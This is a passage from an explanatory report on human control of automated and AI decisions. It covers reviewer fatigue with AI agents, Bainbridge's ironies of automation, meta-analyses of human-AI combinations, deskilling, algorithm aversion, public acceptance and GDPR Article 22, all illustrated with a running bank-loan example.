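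Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents present related actions together for review, and that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI. Employers would also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against reviewers. Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on agents.

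One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while they are under way. The difference is real, but experienced Claude Code users approved less and interrupted more, which suggests that some adaptation is already happening. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that these tools help but can't eliminate the fatigue of a long session. A third objection is that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, and they reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such models.

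Their argument is weakest against handing routine approvals to a classifier, because clicking through hundreds of commands gives people little useful practice and they do it badly. It is much stronger for the cases that come back to the user. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode returns control to somebody who may not have followed the work for an hour, when the agent is most likely to be doing something wrong.

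The bank could leave the routine actions to its classifier and have the officer approve only the plan and the payment. That would cut the officer's prompts from 1,000 a day to 50, leaving more than nine minutes for each.

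## How the level of human control changes reliability

An officer who approves only an agent's plan and its payments no longer looks up employers or corrects records. If the agent breaks down, the officer has to take over that work while out of practice. Reliability is how often the person and the machine together reach the right decision, including when the machine fails, so a design that does better when the machine is working can still be less reliable overall.

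### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the other tasks to an operator, who usually had to watch the automatic system and take over when it went wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation.

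The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who has to step in at once acts on much less information. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have.

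Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the decision, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to reject.

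She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so she argued that this training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

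### Eighteen experiments on the trade-off

Bainbridge's argument implies a prediction that experiments can test. The more of the work a machine does, the better the results should be while it functions, and the worse they should be when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the main test of it, a 2014 meta-analysis by members of the same team. It combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

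The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. Its statistic, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings pair by pair. If *C* pairs have the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs have opposite orders, then without ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose an experiment tests low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If it worsens at each step, tau is −1. If high automation beats low but falls short of medium, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The researchers treated results as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then averaged tau across the experiments:

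| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the predicted trade-off, but individual experiments varied. Five of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown found that it declined with more automation. Tau measures only the direction of an effect, so a small but significant fall counts as much as a disastrous one. The figure for awareness is not entirely separate evidence, because some experiments inferred a lack of awareness from people's errors.

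*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the pooled experiments, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve or sensor failed, the student had to find the cause, order a repair and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. One group worked unaided. The software gave a second group a diagnosis and a third group a diagnosis and a list of actions. For a fourth group, it carried out the actions once the student confirmed them.

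The aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to work without them again, only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble. But students also followed wrong diagnoses, regardless of how automated the aid was. Leaving the actions to students therefore seems to have kept them in practice without making them more sceptical of the diagnoses.

### From analysis to action

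The trade-off was steepest between automation that analyses information and automation that helps to choose or carry out an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is less certain. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. The bank would move from the first kind of automation to the second if its software began to recommend refusal instead of only showing an applicant's score.

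Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern for wrong advice among airline pilots. One aid indicated whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made more correct decisions when its information was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel aircraft movements that contradicted it. The loss was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

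More automation does not always make people cope less well when it fails. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which software either advised people what to do or acted unless they vetoed it. People with only a veto coped better after the software failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that what people do while the software is working matters as well as how much control they formally have.

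In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk of poor performance after a breakdown. The analysis did not identify a safe middle level, so designers have to decide how much of that risk to accept. According to NASA slides, transparency about what the automation is doing can reduce the performance losses. The 18 experiments showed no clear benefit from better displays, but they were too few to rule one out.

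### The dispute over real workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results may not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their own field. The four also gave inconsistent results for routine performance. More automation improved it for airline pilots, worsened it for one military group, and made no difference for the other military group or for air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

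They also doubt that levels of automation are much use to designers. They quote a report by the US aviation regulator on airlines that had defined strict levels for their pilots to follow. Several of these airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit on a single scale.

Jamieson and Skraaning also drew on their own experiment, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect and reported in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator followed procedures with either no software guidance or one of three degrees of it. Higher degrees of automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their measured awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson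 and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested something else. The valve failed, but the software that was helping the operators did not, and good software should help people to manage a fault in the plant. They also object that:

- the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values;
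- the operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect;
- with eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference;
- it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the dispute is about what happens when people lose the automation they rely on. But evidence from experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. For now, the trade-off is reasonably well supported in laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. A hospital or power company should treat it as a risk to test for in its own simulator.

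### Augmentation and synergy

These experiments compare more automation with less, while other research compares people and AI working together with each working alone. Augmentation means the combination does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the combination has to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an example from a single research team, who used the same design for different tasks. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in another they identified birds in photographs:

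| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation without synergy |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |

For the hotel reviews, letting the AI decide alone would have given better results than combining it with people. In terms of the earlier review formula, those participants introduced more errors than they corrected. A company that compared only the first and third columns would miss this and think both combinations were a success.

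Augmentation is still the relevant test when law or ethics requires a person to make the decision. If a hospital can't let software diagnose patients alone, it needs to know whether its doctors do better with the software than without it. But a hospital that keeps doctors in charge because it expects them to improve on the software is assuming synergy, meaning that doctors and software together do better than either would alone.

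### Two meta-analyses

To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of individual scores around their average. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages and *s* is the pooled standard deviation:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Small samples tend to overestimate the difference, and the factor *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for this. Suppose 20 officers with AI get an average of 75 files out of 100 right, another 20 without it get 70, and the standard deviation is 10. Before the correction, the difference is 5/10, or 0.5 standard deviations. For 40 people *J* is about 0.98, so *g* is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of about 0.5 means the average officer with AI does better than roughly 69 per cent of officers without it.

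The 2024 analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two analyses have almost no studies in common.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 tested synergy |
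| Augmentation (*g*, with 95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (*g*, with 95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons (effect sizes) | 370 | 1,955 for augmentation, 171 for synergy |

In both periods, AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This suggests that more capable models have not been enough to close that gap. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so the figures don't show that generative AI has made combinations less successful.

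The results for synergy depend on a much smaller group of experiments in 2026, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen unusual tasks. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because it uses the higher of the scores for the human alone and the AI alone, which partly reflects luck. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the 2026 shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20.

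### Relative skill and division of labour

The averages combine very different results for tasks on which people were better than the AI and tasks on which they were worse. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation fits the bird and hotel examples, but their analysis did not test it.

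People benefited from working with an AI even when it outperformed them. The 2024 analysis found an augmentation effect of 0.74 in those cases, and the 2026 analysis also found larger gains there. Weak performers have the most to gain from following good advice, even if they would do better by following all of it.

In the 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from fixed options, and 0.19 for creating content such as text or pictures. The figure for creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two figures was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has parts that suit each partner, since a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the detail.

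For the same reason, dividing a job between the person and the software should work better than having both do all of it. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. By 2026 there were more, and experiments with some division of labour showed greater augmentation and synergy. At the bank, the software might extract figures from payslips while the officer calls employers.

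The 2026 findings about what makes a combination work are exploratory. The analysis looked at each feature separately, but experiments that divided the labour may also have had better AI, more skilled participants or more suitable tasks. It also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, which increases the chance that some of the patterns are due to chance. The link between division of labour and synergy, with a *p*-value of 0.031, is especially vulnerable to this problem. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 findings but made no significant difference in the 2024 findings. Controlled experiments are needed to show whether explanations or a division of labour cause the improvement.

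AI agents searched the literature for the 2026 review, screened 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers. They will also update the results as new studies appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A model from a different company checked other samples of 30. Its decisions matched the agents' in 90 per cent of cases at screening and 83 per cent for full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small, and two models can make the same mistake. The close match with the 2024 results, which people compiled, is better evidence that the main finding is sound.

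### Loss of skill

Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects people's skills over time. The clearest warning that skills may decline comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). After doctors had begun to use AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than they had before. The study could make this comparison because the clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors who used it on some days worked without it on others.

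The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the fall. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before.

However, the study has important weaknesses. It compared one three-month period with another, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The later patients were somewhat younger, more often male, and had different reasons for having a colonoscopy. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite critics who find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill and note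 that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

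| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any point. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's results reassuring.

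The Norwegian trial is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish decline. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase.

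Automation may not weaken all skills equally. Bainbridge expected manual control to deteriorate, but Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which pilots' manual skills remained largely intact. The pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a person needs when an automated system fails. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of classroom research in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Whether a tool weakens its users' skills may depend on which part of the work it takes over.

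### Choosing a level of control

Whether more automation improves reliability depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose officers at the bank can either make decisions using the software's analysis or supervise software that decides. When the software works, 94 per cent of decisions are right if the officers make them and 96 per cent are right if they supervise. When the data feed breaks and the officers have to work alone, those who have been making decisions get 85 per cent right and those who have been supervising get 70. Supervision therefore raises accuracy by 2 percentage points when the software works and lowers it by 15 when the feed breaks.

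If *a* is the gain, *b* is the loss and mistakes during a failure cost *k* times as much as others, supervision is the better choice as long as the share of applications affected by failures is below:

*a* / (*a* + *kb*)

If the costs are equal, the figure is 2/17, or about 12 per cent. If mistakes during a failure cost ten times as much, perhaps because the bank can't recover the money, it falls to 2/152, or 1.3 per cent. Few organizations know *b*, because they would have to switch the system off to measure it, but a simulator or a planned day without the software would give an estimate.

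Accuracy, failures and the chance to undo a mistake suggest different levels of control:

| Conditions | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| The person is more accurate | The person decides, with the machine as an adviser |
| The machine is more accurate, and people can undo its errors | The machine decides, and people audit a sample and correct mistakes afterwards |
| Each is better at different cases or subtasks | The two divide the work |
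| The machine fails often, and people then have to take over | The machine gathers and analyses information, and the person chooses the action |
| Errors are permanent, and there is time to check | Nothing happens until a person with independent information approves it |
| A failure does its damage within seconds | An automatic safeguard acts, within limits that people set beforehand |

No experiment has compared all these arrangements, and the conditions can conflict. The hardest case is a machine that is more accurate than any available reviewer but whose mistakes are permanent. A human approval gate would increase errors if reviewers spoiled more decisions than they corrected. It could still be worthwhile if reviewers could only block the irreversible action, such as a payment, and a wrongly blocked payment caused at most a delay.

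For sudden failures, Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly people have to respond and whether the process can stop safely. A bank can suspend payments, for example, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can wait several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that the process should not be built.

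A bank that automates most of its decisions can keep its officers in practice by having them decide some applications without the software. Suppose officers working alone get 13 per cent wrong and the software gets 5 per cent wrong. Giving the officers 50 of every 1,000 applications would add about four errors on average.

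## How the level of human control changes trust

Software that gets 5 per cent of loan decisions wrong can help officers who get 13 per cent wrong, but only if they are willing to use it. Applicants don't choose how the bank decides. Officers see hundreds of the software's answers and learn how some of them turned out, while an applicant sees only one, usually without knowing what the bank told anybody else. What makes officers trust a system may therefore have no effect on applicants' trust.

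### Calibrated trust

Trust is the belief that a system will decide well, while reliance is acting on its output. A loan officer with 1,000 files to review in a week may accept the software's answers without trusting them much. Another may trust the software but override it because her manager will blame her for any default. Many studies don't measure trust directly. Experiments often record which method people choose, a measure of reliance, and surveys may ask whether people find a use of AI acceptable.

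John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much follow its wrong answers, as in automation bias, and people who trust it too little reject its right ones. They also considered how specific trust is. For example, an officer whose overall trust in the software is about right may still trust it too much on freelancers and too little on salaried applicants.

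Personal experience is a poor guide to how much to trust an accurate system. If the software gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, an officer who checks 20 decisions has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors and a 26 per cent chance of finding two or more. She may think the software is nearly perfect if she finds none, or wrong at least 10 per cent of the time if she finds two or more.

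### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a person's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one cause in five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers.

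In the first experiment, one group first made 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. A second group saw a statistical model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 per cent larger for the states. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing human forecasters make errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose human forecasts. The 741 people who saw both perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them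 saw it do better.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had seen its forecasts made a closer estimate of about 15. However, in the first experiment, people who had seen the model perform were about as confident in their own forecasts as in the model's, even though their own were worse.

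Beliefs about accuracy didn't fully explain why people relied less on the model after seeing it perform. Even among people in the larger airline experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

Participants thought the model weighed information more consistently and was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their errors. They suggest emphasizing an algorithm's ability to learn, but this would be misleading for a fixed formula such as VioGén's.

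People are not averse to algorithms in general. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice, citing everyday reliance on search engines and film recommendations. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), differences in how studies describe the human and the algorithm may explain some of the conflicting results.

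Whether people rely too much or too little on AI also varies with the task. The mammogram readers described earlier mostly accepted wrong suggestions. But in an aircraft identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The rate of algorithm aversion was 45.1 per cent among the American public and 44.4 per cent at the West Point military academy.

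### The effect of small adjustments

If people abandon an algorithm because they can't prevent its errors, a chance to correct them might bring people back. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast 20 high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between the model and their own judgment. Some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it:

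| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Second (816 people) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

(The first experiment also had a group who saw every forecast and could change it freely, so they had no such choice to make.)

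The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points, even though such a change corrects little of a typical error of 17.5 percentiles. Those who accepted the offer changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect would last after people had seen the model's errors. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how accurate they had been and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to use the model unchanged. They were also more willing to use the model unchanged in the second round (30 per cent against 12 per cent). However, people who could adjust the forecasts freely in the first round made larger errors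 than people who could not adjust them.

People want some control over forecasts made by other people as well as those made by machines. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant, and described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing the earlier participant from 21 to 41 per cent. People also chose the model more often than the earlier participant, despite the same stated accuracy, which fits Logg and colleagues' argument better than the idea that people generally dislike algorithms.

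In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Permission to adjust the forecasts again made people more willing to use the model. Some participants also saw charts of how the temperature, the time of day and other factors affected its predictions. The charts increased use only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. A sample of this size can't rule out a modest benefit from transparency, but the result gives a bank little reason to expect that charts alone will persuade reluctant officers to use a model.

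### Control over how the model is built

Letting people change a forecast gives them control over the outcome. People can also have a say in how developers build the model, which Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) call process control. Their paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the earlier test of outcome control with participants recruited online and added two kinds of process control. Some participants could choose the training algorithm, the method by which the model learns from data. Others could choose the input factors, the facts the model considers.

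| Kind of control | Effect on aversion |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's output | Reduced it, though the results only partly confirmed the earlier findings |
| Choosing the training algorithm | Reduced it |
| Choosing the input factors | Did not reduce it |
| Outcome and process control together | No greater reduction than with one alone |

A bank that already lets its officers adjust scores therefore has little reason to expect that letting them choose the algorithm too would make them use it more. But the test did not cover every kind of control over inputs. Choosing which facts a model considers is more like setting the decision rule than correcting the data in a live case. An officer who corrects a mistyped income can see exactly what the correction fixes, and may respond differently to that kind of control.

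Research on business forecasting offers some support for letting people choose an algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting users choose the model increased their satisfaction and led them to make fewer changes to its forecasts. People did not always pick the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. If so, a bank could give its officers some control, without much risk to accuracy, by letting them choose between two or three models it has already tested.

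### What the public finds acceptable

Officers can gain confidence in a system by adjusting it, but applicants rarely have that chance. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked the Swiss public about automated decisions before and after ChatGPT launched. They surveyed 1,514 adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, language region, education and political orientation.

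The questions covered seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants for interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing prisoners. Averaged over all seven, the share of answers that called an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent. Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision:

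| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Most people still wanted a person and an AI to share the work. The clearest change was a rise in support for excluding AI altogether, while support for AI decisions with a human check fell. The human-check option does not specify whether the decision waits for the check, so it could describe either a gate or a veto. Support for human decisions with AI advice, which the AMA calls augmented intelligence, hardly changed.

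How much human control people wanted depended heavily on the decision. In 2023, about 40 per cent wanted only humans to decide in the most sensitive cases, such as releasing prisoners or ending therapy. Only about 3 per cent thought AI should end therapy without human oversight. People also wanted more human control over loans than they had the year before, although loans were less sensitive than the medical decisions. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

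Two surveys 17 months apart can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because other news about AI appeared in that time. The second survey is also more than three years old, and opinion may have changed again since. Baumann and colleagues stress that they measured acceptance, which differs from trust. Someone might believe that software predicts reoffending more accurately than a judge and still object to letting it decide who leaves prison.

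### Whether a human reviewer seems fairer

People in the survey said they want human involvement, but the survey didn't test whether a reviewer would make them feel better about a particular decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this with 267 people who read about a fictional loan process. The descriptions varied in whether the process included an explanation, a person who looked for and corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and a right to contest the decision. The loan was for either a holiday or a home.

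An explanation made the information seem fairer, and the right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home made no detectable difference. In a more exploratory analysis, adding a human reviewer seemed to make people less confident that the process was consistent and free from bias. Applicants may reasonably worry that one officer will be stricter than another.

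With 267 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and none of them had a real loan at stake. Earlier findings are mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite one study in which public employees considered decisions about themselves fairer when a person and an algorithm shared the work, and another that found no evidence of a benefit. They also note that people tend to judge a process fairer when they like its result, which can hide the effect of the process itself.

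The right to contest a decision gives the applicant some control, whereas oversight gives it to a member of staff. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the applicant can point this out in an appeal, but a reviewer may never notice. However, even when participants could appeal, they sometimes gave low ratings for how much they could express their views and influence the outcome.

### When more trust improves decisions

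The experiments with adjustable forecasts might suggest that giving people a little control makes a system safer. Whether it does depends on how good the system is compared with what people would do otherwise. Let *m* be the model's average error, *h* the average error of people who decide alone, and *x* the error that adjustments add to the model's forecasts. If permission to adjust raises the share of people using the model from *u*₀ to *u*₁, average error falls only when:

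(*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*h* − *m*) > *u*₁*x*

In the second round of the third forecasting experiment, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5. In the first experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who used it from 32 to 76 per cent. If the same errors applied there, a rough estimate is that this wider use would reduce average error by 0.44 × 6.3, or about 2.8 percentiles, before counting any error the adjustments added. Since 76 per cent of people would be using the adjusted forecasts, allowing adjustments would reduce average error overall as long as they added less than about 3.6 percentiles to the model's own error.

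If the model were worse than people, *h* − *m* would be negative. If its average error were 30 percentiles and adjustments didn't change that, the same rise in use would increase the overall average error from about 26 to 29. The option to make small adjustments is not evidence that a model is accurate, so a supplier could offer it to make a poor system more popular. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might be unwilling to use a much less accurate model, but they did not test one.

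A reviewer who accepts every output could also make a system more popular, but the extra trust would be unearned. Some companies seem to expect customers to prefer advice from people. Logg and colleagues observe that businesses selling algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often present it as purely human. But the loan experiment gives little reason to think that a reviewer reliably makes a decision seem fairer, so a bank may spend money on a nominal reviewer without reassuring its applicants.

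Distrust can also lead to worse results. In the airline forecasting experiments, people who relied on their own forecasts after seeing the model's errors earned an average bonus of about 30 cents, while the model's forecasts would have earned them about 49. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, so a programme that rejected AI to satisfy public opinion might find fewer. Distrust is still sensible when a system's errors are serious or unexplained. People who received false Robodebt notices, for example, were right to doubt the calculation.

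### Evidence that would justify trust

To deserve trust, a system has to do well against a realistic alternative. Telling officers that the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time doesn't help them much unless they also know how often they would be wrong on the same files. Each claim that a bank might make about its system needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software decides better than staff | Error rates for both on the same cases, checked against later outcomes |
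| It works for applicants of every kind | Separate error rates for groups such as freelancers |
| The reviewer catches mistakes | The share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and of right answers that the reviewer spoils |
| Applicants can correct errors | The number of appeals, how many succeed and how long they take |
| The earlier results still apply | New tests after an update or a change in the applicants |

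An outside auditor should be able to check these figures, since the bank benefits if people believe them. Even good evidence may not persuade people. Most participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had direct evidence that the model was better, yet many bet against it. The bank could combine the comparison with a limited power to adjust scores, then measure whether the adjustments help.

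The number of appeals can be a misleading measure of applicants' trust. If few people contest their refusals, they may be satisfied, or they may not know that they can appeal or which fact to challenge. To tell these cases apart, the bank could check a random sample of uncontested refusals. If many of them involved mistyped incomes, the low number of appeals would not be a sign of well-founded trust.

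## What the law counts as human control, and who answers for errors

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

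The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organization may automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract with that person makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorizes it. An organization that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

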